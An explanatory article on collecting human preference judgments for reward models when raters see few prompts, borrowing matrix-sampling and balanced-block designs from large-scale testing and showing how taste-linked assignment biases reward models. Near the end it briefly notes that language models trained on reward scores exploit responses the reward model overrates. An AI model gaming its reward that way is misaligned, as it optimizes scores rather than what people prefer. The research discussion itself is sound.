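# Designing preference collection when each rater judges only a few prompts

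## What is a preference dataset, and which judgments are missing from it?

A preference dataset is a collection of human judgments about AI systems' responses. A typical entry contains a prompt, two responses to it, and which response one person preferred. Developers use these datasets mainly for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train a reward model on the judgments to score any response to any prompt, then train a language model to produce responses that score highly.

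Raters (the people who judge, also called annotators or labelers) almost never see all the prompts. With 1,000 raters and 100,000 prompts there are 100 million possible judgments, and a project that buys one judgment per prompt gets a thousandth of them. Designing a preference collection means choosing which judgments to buy and working out what one can infer from them about the rest. Testing agencies long ago addressed the same problem with matrix sampling, which gives different samples of questions to different samples of students.

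### From choices to a reward model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, whose training procedure much later work follows. The team hired about 40 contractors and gathered some 33,000 prompts for the reward model, partly from customers and partly from the contractors. For each prompt, a contractor ranked four to nine responses. A ranking of K responses implies K(K−1)/2 pairwise choices, so each ranking produced 6 to 36 of them. Because these choices are far from independent, the reward model overfitted within a single pass when the team shuffled them together as separate data points. The team then switched to processing all the pairs from one prompt together. To save money, the team had only one contractor label each comparison in most cases.

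Turning choices into scores takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which ties the chance that a person prefers response A to response B to the difference between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a chance of 50 percent. A lead of 1 gives 73 percent, and a lead of 2 gives 88 percent.

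*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes how the fitting works. The developer takes a pretrained language model and replaces its final layer with one that outputs a single number. For each recorded choice, the training program computes the two scores, converts their difference into a probability with the formula, and takes the negative logarithm of the probability of the choice the rater made. If A's score is 1 higher than B's, this loss is 0.31 when the rater chose A and 1.31 when the rater chose B. The program then makes small adjustments to the model's parameters to lower the average loss over the dataset.

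The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change it, and a score of 4.2 has no meaning by itself. The formula also has no term for the rater. If 70 percent of raters choose A on some prompt, the best-fitting difference is log(0.7/0.3), about 0.85, regardless of who the other 30 percent are or how strongly they feel.

A reward model can learn from sparse data because it uses the same parameters to score every prompt, so a choice about one cooking question also changes its scores for answers to other cooking questions. To test whether reward models can also predict the choices of new people, Ouyang and colleagues split their labelers into five groups, trained models on four and predicted the choices of the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6 percent, against 72.4 percent for labelers in the training groups. Two labelers agreed about 73 percent of the time,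 so the models did nearly as well as another labeler would have. But all five groups came from one small pool of contractors, so this is weak evidence about anyone else.

### The rater-by-prompt matrix

A table with one row per rater and one column per prompt shows which judgments are missing. Suppose four raters each compare a response from model A with one from model B on four prompts. The full crossing below shows what every rater would answer on every prompt. The other patterns keep only some of those answers, and a dot marks each judgment that nobody collected.

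| | Full crossing | Separate batches | Overlapping assignment | One judgment per rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | `A A B A` | `A A · ·` | `A A · ·` | `A · · ·` |
| Rater 2 | `A B B A` | `A B · ·` | `· B B ·` | `· B · ·` |
| Rater 3 | `B A B B` | `· · B B` | `· · B B` | `· · B ·` |
| Rater 4 | `A A A B` | `· · A B` | `A · · B` | `· · · B` |

The full matrix, in which every rater judges every prompt, shows that 9 of 16 judgments favor model A, that prompt 3 goes to B by three to one, and that Rater 3 likes A least. Separate batches hide some of this. Raters 1 and 2 together chose A in three of four judgments, and Raters 3 and 4 in one of four, but we can't tell from the batches alone whether the raters differ or the prompts do. In the full matrix, both do. The overlapping assignment also uses eight judgments, but each rater shares a prompt with two others, which gives some basis for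 comparing them. With one judgment per rater, every comparison between prompts is also a comparison between different people.

Full crossing is rare. In *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), 123 raters in the United States each judged all 350 deliberately provocative conversations with a chatbot, filling 43,050 cells. The researchers later removed 19 raters for low-quality work, leaving 36,400. The raters judged the safety of single conversations rather than choosing between two responses, but the matrix works the same way. In a companion set of 990 conversations, each of the 173 raters saw only some of the conversations. Each conversation received 60 to 70 ratings, so about 35 to 40 percent of the cells are full.

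The usual example of separate batches is the Stanford toxicity dataset. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, asked 17,280 people to rate 20 random social media comments each, from a stock of 107,620, with five people to a comment. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, note that the same raters worked through the same batch of 20. Five raters out of 17,280 means that about 0.03 percent of the cells are full. (Five ratings per comment come to 538,100, or 31 per person, so some people presumably took more than one batch.)

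Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models, comes close to one judgment per rater. A visitor writes any prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models that the platform picks, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad"; the names appear only after the vote, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024, or 2.7 per user. Since visitors write their own prompts, most columns hold a single judgment. The site had passed 3 million votes by April 2025 (*The Leaderboard Illusion*, 2025), but votes of this kind mostly add new rows and columns and leave the matrix as empty as before.

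Datasets that developers can use for training vary just as much. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) deliberately built overlap into their Community Alignment dataset. Their paper, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, compares it with two older datasets: HH, from Anthropic, and PRISM, which recruited a more diverse set of raters. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected three to five judgments for every comparison.

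| Dataset | Raters | Size | Judgments per rater | Raters per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES, 350 conversations | 123 | 43,050 ratings | 350 | 123 |
| Stanford toxicity | 17,280 | 107,620 comments | batches of 20 | 5 |
| HH | 115 | 169,352 comparisons | about 1,470 (mean) | 1 |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 27,172 comparisons | 19 (median) | 1 |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 233,319 comparisons | 67 (median) | 10 or more on 2,582 prompts |
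| HelpSteer3-Preference | over 6,400 | 40,476 comparisons | roughly 20 to 30 (mean) | 3 to 5 |
| Chatbot Arena, January 2024 | 90,051 | 243,329 votes | 2.7 (mean) | mostly 1 |

Even these counts are shaky in places: Chiang and colleagues give HH 143 raters, not 115.

Some judgments are missing because nobody generated the response that a person would have preferred. These gaps do not appear in the matrix, and no assignment of raters to prompts can fill them. Zhang and colleagues had 21 language models answer everyday prompts and checked sets of four answers for the values they expressed. On average, only 15 percent of the sets contained an answer that leaned toward traditional values, although many of the people they surveyed preferred such answers.

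### What is public in 2026

Very little is known about how the leading companies fill their matrices. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, Lambert calls this one of the most opaque parts of the process. No open model comes with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect them, and the balance between human and AI judgments in the newest models is unknown. Lambert reports that a small contract with a data vendor costs around $500,000 and runs for about six weeks, with weekly deliveries, and that buyers expect to throw out more of the early batches than of the later ones. Companies also collect choices from ordinary users inside their products.

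Anthropic says in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that it engages workers through data work platforms for "preference selection", among other tasks. The passage on these workers does not state how many there are, how many judgments they make or how prompts are assigned. Incomplete disclosure is common among AI companies. Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) reports that they averaged 40 points out of 100 on a transparency index covering many subjects. Most evidence on preference collection therefore comes from academic and openly released datasets, which may not resemble the private ones.

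### Why a cell is empty

The harm from missing judgments depends more on why they are missing than on how many there are. Statisticians distinguish three kinds of missing data, following Donald Rubin's work in the 1970s.

Data are missing completely at random when the chance of a gap does not depend on the people, the prompts or the answers. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and showed each person 20 prompts drawn at random from 60. Two thirds of the possible judgments are therefore missing completely at random. The average of the collected answers to a prompt is an unbiased estimate of the average if all 15,000 people had answered. About 5,000 people judged each prompt, and about 1,600 judged both prompts in any given pair.

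Data are "missing at random" when the chance of a gap depends only on what the collector has recorded. The name misleads many readers, since the gaps can be very uneven. Chatbot Arena, for example, more often shows pairs of models whose order is still uncertain. That choice depends on earlier votes and not on how the current visitor would vote, so Chiang and colleagues can correct for it by weighting each vote by one over the probability of showing that pair. A vote on a pair with probability 0.02 counts 50 times, and one on a pair with probability 0.10 counts 10 times. The correction covers only the choice of models, because nobody knows the probability that a given person visits the site, asks a given question and votes.

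Data are missing not at random when the chance that an answer is missing depends on the answer itself, even after accounting for all the recorded data. Filtering for agreement creates gaps of this kind. Wang and colleagues asked raters to score each pair from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), then kept the three scores closest to one another. They dropped the whole comparison if those three still lay more than two points apart. Suppose five raters answer −2, −2, −1, 2 and 3. Their average is 0, an even split, but the filter keeps −2, −2 and −1, so the dataset records a clear preference for the first response. The filter may have removed careless ratings or real differences in preference, and a user who receives only the filtered score cannot tell which. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the filter is partly responsible for the high agreement between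 raters in the released data (0.89, where 1 is perfect).

Raters can also create gaps by skipping prompts. Ouyang and colleagues told their raters to skip prompts where the task was very unclear, and a person who finds a prompt unclear may well have judged it differently from those who did not. A collector generally cannot tell from the collected data whether a judgment's absence is related to what the judgment would have been, because checking would require the missing judgments. A collector who assigns prompts at random and records every skip can at least tell which gaps came from the random assignment.

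### What the collection is meant to estimate

A pattern of gaps that is harmless for one purpose can be fatal for another, so the target quantity has to come first. Five different targets appear in the literature, often under the single word "preferences":

- The share on one prompt is the fraction of the population that prefers A to B there.
- The average over prompts is the mean of those shares over all prompts of interest. Leaderboards report it as a win rate.
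- Average utility is the mean, over the population, of how much each person values a response. It can rank two responses differently from the win rate, as Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, explain, because a vote does not record how strongly the voter feels.
- The spread between people is the extent of real differences in what they prefer, as opposed to random error in their answers.
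- One person's preferences are what that person would choose, including on prompts the person has not seen.

A study can divide 1,000 judgments among people and prompts in different ways. If 1,000 people judge the same prompt, the estimated share who prefer response A has a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points, but the data contain nothing about any other prompt. If 1,000 people each judge a different random prompt, the average share over prompts is equally precise, but the estimate for any one prompt is either 0 or 100 percent. If ten people each judge the same 100 prompts, the standard error on how often each person prefers A is about 5 points, but the data give a poor estimate of preferences in the population those ten came from.

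Pandita and colleagues found the same tension in a simulation. They resampled real ratings to create one artificial model that matched the human raters and another with 30 percent of its ratings scrambled, then looked for the smallest number of ratings that could separate the two. On a set of offensiveness ratings, a measure that used only the most common label for each item needed 5,000 ratings and worked best with one rater per item. A measure that used the whole distribution of labels needed only 1,000 and worked best with 100 raters on each of ten items. The simulation compared models and did not train a reward model, but it shows how much the best design can change when only the measure changes.

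Sparse collection is worst at measuring how much preferences differ between people. Suppose 70 percent of votes on a prompt go to response A. It could be that 70 percent of people firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B, or that everyone is nearly indifferent and has a 70 percent chance of picking A. With one judgment per rater, these two populations produce identical data, however many raters take part. Asking each person the same question twice, independently, would distinguish them, because everyone in the first population would repeat their answer but only 58 percent of the second would.

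## How do large tests describe a population when each person answers only part?

Testing agencies work with the same kind of sparse matrix, with students in place of raters and test questions, or items, in place of prompts. Large national and international assessments report results for groups of students, not individuals, so they can leave most of the matrix empty.

### Samples of people and samples of items

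Gonzalez and Eltinge, in *Multiple Matrix Sampling*, trace the idea of giving each person only part of a test to researchers at the Educational Testing Service (ETS) in the early 1950s. One of them, Frederic Lord, tested it on real data. To estimate how a population of 1,000 people would score on a 70-item test, we could give the whole test to 100 of them or give each of the 1,000 a different sample of seven items. Either way we collect 7,000 answers. Lord (1961), in *Estimating Norms by Item Sampling*, found that the second method gave a slightly better estimate of the distribution of scores than the first did in most cases. Later authors usually cite the 1962 journal version. Shoemaker, in the first book on the method (1973), called it multiple matrix sampling because it samples both the rows and the columns of the matrix of people and items.

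Because items are assigned at random, the missing answers are missing completely at random. The share of correct answers to each item is therefore an unbiased estimate of the share of the whole population that would answer it correctly. Averaging these estimates over all the items gives an estimate of the population's average score on the whole test. This works without anyone finishing the test and without a theory of ability, but it assumes that a person's answer to an item doesn't depend on which other items come with it.

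A made-up example shows why it helps to spread the answers across more people. Suppose the average score is 60 percent, and both people's scores and the items' difficulties have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. If 100 people from a large population each take the complete test, the standard error of the average score is 1.5 points. If 1,000 people instead answer seven items each, with each item going to 100 people, the standard error is about 0.7 points. The second design adds some error because a person may happen to draw items that suit them, but it removes much more by testing ten times as many people. Lord (1965), in *Item Sampling in Test Theory and in Research Design*, derived error formulas for such designs and concluded that the studies that could gain from them were typically studies of group means.

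Giving one item each to 7,000 people would lower the standard error only slightly more, to about 0.55. *BIB Spiraling*, a short guide from the American Institutes for Research, notes that this extreme design gives the smallest error but makes little economic sense, because recruiting each person costs money. The design would also hide how much people differ. The variance of a test score depends on the covariance between every pair of items, and estimating a covariance takes people who answered both items, which nobody does when each person gets only one. In Lord's design, each of the 1,000 people answers seven items and so supplies 21 pairs. That gives 21,000 observations for the 2,415 pairs in a 70-item test, or about nine per pair.

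### NAEP's redesign

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), the US government's regular survey of what students know, used matrix sampling from its first data collection in 1969. *The NAEP Primer* (Beaton, Rogers and colleagues, 2011) describes early sessions in which up to 12 randomly chosen students from a school sat together for less than an hour. A tape recorder played the items aloud so that weak readers could still show what they knew in mathematics, which meant everyone in the room had to have the same booklet.

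This arrangement had two weaknesses. No student answered items from different booklets, so nobody could compute how answers to those items were correlated. Each item also reached relatively few schools, and students in the same school tend to resemble one another. In 1983 ETS won the contract with a plan that addressed both weaknesses, Messick, Beaton and colleagues (1983), *National Assessment of Educational Progress Reconsidered*. From the 1983–84 assessment on, NAEP grouped its items into blocks and its blocks into overlapping forms. It handed out the forms in rotation so that neighboring students had different ones, which meant it had to stop using tape recorders. This system is called balanced incomplete block (BIB) spiraling. It is "incomplete" because no form contains every block, and "spiraling" because the forms are rotated.

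Reaching more schools can make estimates much more precise. Suppose NAEP collects 1,200 answers to a block, and a fifth of the variation in answers lies between schools. If all 12 students in a session take the block, the answers come from 100 schools, and the variance of their average is 3.2 times that of a simple random sample of students. If only about five of the 12 take it, the answers come from about 250 schools and the factor falls to about 1.8. The batches of 20 comments in the Stanford toxicity dataset resemble NAEP's older layout, since comments in different batches seldom share a rater.

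### A design with five blocks and ten forms

The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), which runs NAEP, describes a small balanced design in *Example of a BIB Design* (2009). Ten equivalent groups of students each receive one of ten forms, and each form holds two of the five blocks A to E.

| Form | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First block | A | B | C | D | E | A | B | C | D | E |
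| Second block | B | C | D | E | A | C | D | E | A | B |

Block A comes first in forms 1 and 6 and second in forms 5 and 9. Each of the other blocks also appears four times, twice in each position. If we arrange the blocks in a circle, forms 1 to 5 contain the five pairs of neighbors and forms 6 to 10 contain the five pairs that are two steps apart, so each of the ten possible pairs appears exactly once.

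Two equations show which designs of this kind are possible. With b forms of k blocks each, t blocks in total, r appearances of each block and λ meetings of each pair:

b × k = t × r

r × (k − 1) = λ × (t − 1)

Here the equations are 10 × 2 = 5 × 4 and 4 × 1 = 1 × 4. A design must satisfy both equations, but satisfying them does not guarantee that a design exists. With 5,000 students, each form goes to 500 students, each block to 2,000, and each pair of blocks to 500.

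When every block appears equally often, the estimates for each are about equally precise. Gonzalez and Rutkowski give a simple example of unequal appearances in *Principles of multiple matrix booklet designs and parameter recovery in large-scale assessments*. If there are only two forms, AB and BC, everyone answers block B but only half answer each of A and C, so the estimates for A and C are less precise.

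Each block appears equally often in each booklet position so that fatigue affects all blocks equally. *An NCME Instructional Module on Booklet Designs in Large-Scale Assessments* (Frey, Hartig and Rupp, 2009) reports that in the 2003 round of PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, students gave about 10 percent more correct answers to an item of average difficulty at the start of a booklet than at the end. If one block always came last, its items would look harder than they are. Rotating the blocks spreads this effect evenly but doesn't remove it, so the estimates still describe how students do on a test of that length.

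A design can balance how often blocks are paired without balancing the positions in which they appear. Frey and colleagues show a design with seven blocks and seven three-block forms in which every pair of blocks appears together once, but block 1 always comes first and block 7 always comes last. NAEP used the same seven combinations but ordered the blocks so that each appears once in each position: ABD, BCE, CDF, DEG, EFA, FGB and GAC.

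Balanced pairs link all the blocks through students who took both blocks in a pair, so analysts can estimate the correlation between any two blocks. With only the forms AB and BC, no student answers both A and C, so no one can directly compute the correlation between those blocks. NAEP's statisticians needed these correlations because they planned to place all students on a single scale of reading ability and were seriously concerned that reading might not be one ability.

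None of this fully protects against carryover, where working on one block changes the answers to the next. An algebra block is probably easier after another algebra block than after geometry. In the five-block example, A comes before B in form 1 and no form has B before A, so an effect of A on B would go unnoticed. Covering both orders would take 20 forms. PISA 2006 was larger, with 13 blocks and four positions, and Frey and colleagues calculate that using every combination in every order would have required 17,160 booklets.

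A design with all these kinds of balance still needs random assignment. If stronger students tended to receive form 1, blocks A and B would look easier than they are, however the forms were arranged. Spiraling makes the groups comparable by giving each form to a nearly equal number of students within and across classrooms.

Designers also give up some balance on purpose. NCES's *Example of a Partially Balanced Incomplete Block (pBIB) Design* has eight blocks, four from each of two content areas. Full pair balance would take 28 forms, but the example uses 16. Every pair of blocks from the same area appears together on a form, but each block is paired with only one from the other area, so 12 of the 28 possible pairs never occur. This suits an agency that needs correlations mainly within each area. NAEP went further in 1988, when it began to assess each student in a single subject. That reduced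 the number of booklets but made correlations between subjects impossible to estimate.

### TIMSS and a simulation of sparser forms

The Trends in International Mathematics and Science Study (TIMSS) shows how little each student needs to answer. Its 2007 mathematics test for eighth graders had 215 items in 14 blocks. Each student took one of 14 booklets, which held two mathematics blocks, or roughly 31 items, and two science blocks. Mullis and Martin (2019) put the total testing time for all the items at ten and a half hours, but each student was tested for only 90 minutes. Every mathematics block appeared in two booklets, so at most 14 of the 91 possible pairs of mathematics blocks appeared together. The design links all the blocks in a chain but is far from full pair balance.

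Gonzalez and Rutkowski simulated what happens as forms get shorter. They created 4,000 artificial students, half with high socioeconomic status and half with low. Ability had an overall average of about 0 and a standard deviation of about 1, and the two groups' averages lay about 1.4 apart. Half of each group attended one type of school and half another, with no true difference between the school types. There were 56 items, and the chance that a student with ability θ would answer one correctly was:

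P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The difficulty b ranged from −1 to 1 across the items. The discrimination a, which measures how sharply an item separates stronger from weaker students, ranged from 0.5 to 1.5.

Gonzalez and Rutkowski gave the students either all 56 items or a subset set by one of three incomplete designs. The first design used NAEP's seven three-block forms and gave each student 24 items. The second arranged the same seven blocks in a chain of pairs (AB, BC and so on, back to GA) and gave each student 16 items. The third divided the pool into 14 smaller blocks and again paired each with the next, much as TIMSS does, so each student got eight items. The researchers then estimated the items' properties and the students' abilities from the answers alone, and averaged the results over 100 runs.

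| | 8 items | 16 items | 24 items | 56 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers per item (approximate) | 570 | 1,150 | 1,700 | 4,000 |
| Correlation of estimated and true difficulty | 0.983 | 0.994 | 0.996 | 0.999 |
| Correlation of estimated and true discrimination | 0.936 | 0.966 | 0.972 | 0.992 |
| Correlation of estimated and true ability | 0.869 | 0.925 | 0.946 | 0.974 |
| Standard deviation of estimated ability (true value 0.99) | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
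| Estimated gap between the groups (true value 1.39) | 1.10 | 1.24 | 1.30 | 1.36 |

Estimates of item difficulty nearly matched the true values, even when students answered only a seventh of the pool. The estimated overall average ability was within about 0.03 of the truth in every design, and the estimates for the two school types stayed close together, as they should. Estimates of individual students' ability were less accurate, and the estimated gap between the socioeconomic groups shrank by a fifth.

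The gap shrank because of how the analysis handled uncertainty. A student who answers eight items correctly may be very able or merely lucky, so the estimation method pulls every student's estimate toward the population average, and it pulls harder when there are fewer answers. This lowers the average estimate for high-status students and raises it for low-status students. Testing ten times as many students with eight items each would leave the gap near 1.10, since the pull depends on the number of answers per student. The bias enters when an analyst estimates each person's ability and then averages the estimates. Comparing the share of each group that answered a given item correctly avoids this bias, because random assignment keeps the comparison fair. NAEP's remedy, which dates from its 1983–84 data, was to use plausible values, which are several random draws from the range of abilities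 consistent with a student's answers and background.

The simulation makes sparse designs look better than they would in practice. Gonzalez and Rutkowski point out that their simulated students followed the formula exactly, had normally distributed abilities, never tired and never skipped an item. The designs also differed in how much data they collected, which explains part of the difference in precision. The 56-item design collected 224,000 answers and the eight-item design only 32,000. With 224,000 answers, the eight-item design could have included 28,000 students and collected 4,000 answers per item. Its difficulty estimates would then probably have been about as good as those of the full design, but the shrunken gap would have remained.

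### Splitting a questionnaire

Survey researchers borrowed the method mainly to make long interviews shorter. The US Census Bureau used a version as early as 1970, when it gave one long form to 15 percent of the population and another to 5 percent. In the best-known study, from 1995, Raghunathan and Grizzle proposed splitting up the Cancer Risk Behavior Survey, an interview that usually took 30 minutes and sometimes 50. Random people would get random parts of the questionnaire, so that answers to the unasked questions would be missing completely at random.

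Raghunathan and Grizzle's main difficulty was that some questions would never appear together, which ruled out the usual ways of estimating how those questions were related. They used multiple imputation to predict the missing answers from the ones people did give. To check the approach, they took data from the full questionnaire, deleted answers as a split design would have done, and compared estimates for 12 variables. Gonzalez and Eltinge report that the estimated proportions were very close to those from the full data. Standard errors were generally larger than with the full data, but the increase was smaller with imputation than with the remaining answers alone.

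The three-form design is a simpler version. It divides the questionnaire into a common core, X, and three other modules, A, B and C. Everyone answers X, and each form adds two of the other modules (A and B, A and C, or B and C). Cooney, Creel and colleagues (2020), in *Split Questionnaire Design Literature Review*, explain that the core holds questions that need high precision or that help predict the missing answers. Anchor prompts can play the same role in a preference dataset. Suppose each module has 25 questions and 1,000 people answer each form. Each person answers 75 questions instead of 100. All 3,000 people answer the core, and 2,000 answer each of the other modules. For any two questions from different non-core modules, 1,000 people answer both.

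Designers disagree about which questions should go together. Putting closely related questions in different modules makes missing answers easier to predict, because an answer to one question helps predict the other. But people find it easier to answer questions on one topic in a row, and some questions only make sense after others. Peytchev (2023), in *Split Questionnaire Design Final Report*, compared the two approaches on data from the 2019 National Survey of College Graduates, a US government survey. One split mostly followed the survey's topics, and the other moved questions around to improve the predictions. With the better of two imputation methods, both splits gave estimates that were off by an average of 3 percent of their value, with standard errors 1.67 times those of the full data. Discarding nearly two thirds of a simple random sample would increase standard errors by the same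 amount. Peytchev recommends the topical split because the statistical one took more work and brought no visible benefit.

### Burden and response rates

The case for shorter forms also depends on how people respond to them. In a 1988 study, Munger and Loyd mailed a random sample of school principals either a full questionnaire or one with only a sample of the items. The shorter version had a significantly higher response rate. Cooney and colleagues, however, describe the evidence that longer surveys discourage people from responding as mixed, with some significant effects, especially in surveys that people fill in by themselves.

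Length seems to affect the quality of answers more consistently. In a national survey of high school seniors, Herzog and Bachman found in 1981 that accuracy was likely to decline beyond a certain length, as students lost motivation. Tired respondents may give the same answer to a series of questions. Interviewers for the US Consumer Expenditure Survey, which takes about 65 minutes, reported that people learned to deny spending money on something because admitting it led to more questions. Raters who compare long AI responses for hours may well take similar shortcuts. Because raters are usually paid to finish, careless answers are probably a bigger concern than refusals.

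There is still little direct evidence that splitting a questionnaire solves these problems. Nearly all the studies in Cooney and colleagues' review deleted answers from complete data. Because the respondents had already sat through the full interview, these studies cannot show whether people would answer a shorter one differently or be more likely to take part. One exception is a survey in Pakistan, where Ahmed and colleagues compared a split questionnaire with a full one in 2015 and found no significant differences in the estimates. Peytchev concludes that only an experiment can measure the benefits for response rates and accuracy.

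### What changes with preference judgments

The argument from random assignment applies unchanged to preference collection, though it supports conclusions only about the group the raters came from. Most other parts of the testing approach need adapting.

Preference judgments, unlike test items, usually have no correct answer. In the simulation, a student with a higher θ is more likely to answer each item correctly, so a single number can summarize the student and each answer helps to estimate it. Choosing response A over response B doesn't indicate greater ability, and if the order of the responses is random, we can't learn anything about a rater's taste from how often they picked the first one. A useful rater score would have to measure something specific, such as a liking for short answers, and a higher score would make the rater more likely to choose A on some prompts and less likely on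 others. The Bradley–Terry formula has the same form as the formula for test items but has no term for the person.

People's tastes also vary in more than one way. Someone who likes short answers may or may not like answers that are formal, blunt, or refuse risky requests. Tests can cover several abilities too. TIMSS 2007 reported eight mathematics scales, but its designers chose these in advance and wrote items for each. Gonzalez and Rutkowski cite a rule of thumb of 20 to 30 items per scale. Researchers have no agreed list of the ways people's preferences for AI responses differ. To discover them, a researcher needs raters who have each judged several kinds of prompts, just as NAEP needed pairs of blocks to check whether reading was a single ability. Pairing every block of prompts with every other is impractical at the scale of training data. If a developer divided 100,000 prompts into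 1,000 blocks and gave each rater two blocks, covering every pair would take 499,500 forms.

Preference data also have far fewer judgments per prompt than test data have answers per item. Even in the sparsest simulated design, each item had about 570 answers, so its difficulty was easy to estimate. Many preference datasets have only one judgment per prompt, so a reward model has to rely on judgments of other prompts. This requires assumptions about how prompts resemble one another, which a simple average of test answers does not.

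Another difference is that NAEP publishes averages for large groups, in which random errors on individual items mostly cancel, while a reward model has to score individual responses, including ones that no rater has seen. Training a language model on those scores favors the responses that the reward model overrates, so errors that would mostly cancel in an average can affect what the language model learns.

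## How does the assignment of prompts to raters bias or weaken a reward model?

A reward model becomes biased when raters' tastes influence which prompts they judge. Collecting more judgments in the same way makes the model more precise but doesn't correct the bias.

### Thin but random coverage

Suppose 60 percent of a population prefers a concise answer to a long one on every coding prompt, and a developer asks one randomly chosen person about each prompt. A reward model that treats all coding prompts alike effectively averages these judgments. With n judgments, the standard error of the average is √(0.6 × 0.4 / n), which is about 5 percentage points for 100 judgments and half a point for 10,000.

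Reward models depend on this pooling. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out that raters usually compare each response only once, so N responses yield N/2 comparisons. Estimating a separate score for each response would take at least on the order of N log N comparisons. For 100,000 responses, that is about a million, but the developer has only 50,000. A reward model avoids this requirement by computing scores from features of the text. Sun and colleagues prove that its estimates approach the true score differences as comparisons accumulate, provided that true scores vary smoothly with those features and the network meets some technical conditions.

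Their justification for the Bradley–Terry formula also assumes that raters' personal biases follow the same distribution on every prompt. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) builds a similar condition into its formal model by drawing a rater uniformly at random for each comparison. This random assignment makes the expected share of votes on each prompt equal the population's share, though it doesn't remove every bias.

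Pooling works less well when features of the responses tend to occur together. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, tested this on a dataset that scores responses for truthfulness and instruction following. They computed artificial preferences by weighting truthfulness at one quarter and instruction following at three quarters, then trained reward models on sets of 15,000 comparisons with different correlations between the two qualities. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy fell only from 69.3 to 67.6 percent on new pairs similar to the training data, but from 64.5 to 57.8 percent on pairs where one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better. Highly correlated training data contained few such pairs, so it provided little evidence about how to weigh one quality against the other. Collecting more data at random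 would eventually fix this, unless the correlation is perfect.

### When assignment follows taste

Now suppose the population consists of two equal groups. People in the brevity group prefer the concise answer 90 percent of the time and people in the detail group 30 percent of the time, whatever the topic. The population share is therefore 60 percent on every prompt. But the brevity group supplies 90 percent of the judgments on coding prompts, and the detail group supplies 90 percent of those on medical prompts. The observed shares are then:

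Coding: 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30% = 84%

Medical: 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 30% = 36%

| | Coding | Medical |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the population preferring the concise answer | 60% | 60% |
| Share in the collected judgments | 84% | 36% |
| Score difference learned under random assignment | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Score difference learned from these judgments | 1.66 | −0.58 |

The score differences are log-odds, such as log(0.84/0.16) = 1.66. The reward model receives the prompt and the responses but not the rater's identity, so it learns a difference between raters as a difference between topics. A language model trained on its scores would learn to give long medical answers, although most people prefer concise ones.

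A general formula shows when this happens. Let w be a person's relative chance of judging a prompt on some topic, and p that person's chance of preferring the concise answer:

observed share = population share + Cov(w, p) / mean(w)

For coding prompts, w is 0.9 in the brevity group and 0.1 in the detail group. The covariance is 0.12 and the mean of w is 0.5, which gives a bias of 24 percentage points. The bias vanishes if everyone has the same chance of judging the prompt or if everyone has the same taste. It doesn't depend on the number of judgments, so collecting 10,000 medical judgments instead of 100 only gives the developer a more precise estimate of 36 percent. Milder imbalances cause less bias, but the reward model gets the majority preference on medical prompts backwards once the detail group supplies more than two thirds of the judgments.

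Common checks would miss the problem. The observed share preferring "concise" averages exactly 60 percent over the two topics. Held-out accuracy would even favor the biased model, because held-out judgments normally come from the same assignment. The biased model predicts "concise" for coding and "long" for medicine, so it matches 84 percent of the held-out coding judgments and 64 percent of the medical ones, or 74 percent overall. An unbiased model, which would always predict "concise", matches only 60 percent. Tested on randomly assigned people, the biased model would match 50 percent and the unbiased one 60. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) found a related gap on three benchmark tasks, where learned rewards had high test accuracy but led to poor behavior when the researchers optimized for them. It studied causes including irrelevant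 features and noisy preferences, but not the assignment of raters.

Recording who made each judgment helps an analyst identify the groups and see that the topic makes no difference. The brevity group still supplies a tenth of the medical judgments, and 90 percent of those favor the concise answer. If nobody in that group judged medical prompts, the analyst couldn't separate the raters' taste from the effect of the topic, even with complete records of the raters.

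### How assignment comes to follow taste

The most common cause is probably that users write their own prompts, as they do on Chatbot Arena and in companies' products. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who are more likely both to ask about niche topics and to prefer detailed answers full of jargon. A reward model trained on their votes may learn to favor jargon on those topics, even though a layperson with the same question would want something else.

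Developers also link raters to prompts on purpose when they send medical prompts to doctors and coding prompts to programmers. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the judgments are for. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for raters: they can extend the designers' own judgments to new cases, provide evidence about some fact, or exercise authority as representatives of the public. Doctors are the right people to ask whether a dosage is correct, but they are a poor sample for estimating how much detail the public wants. When a doctor picks the better response, that single choice combines both judgments.

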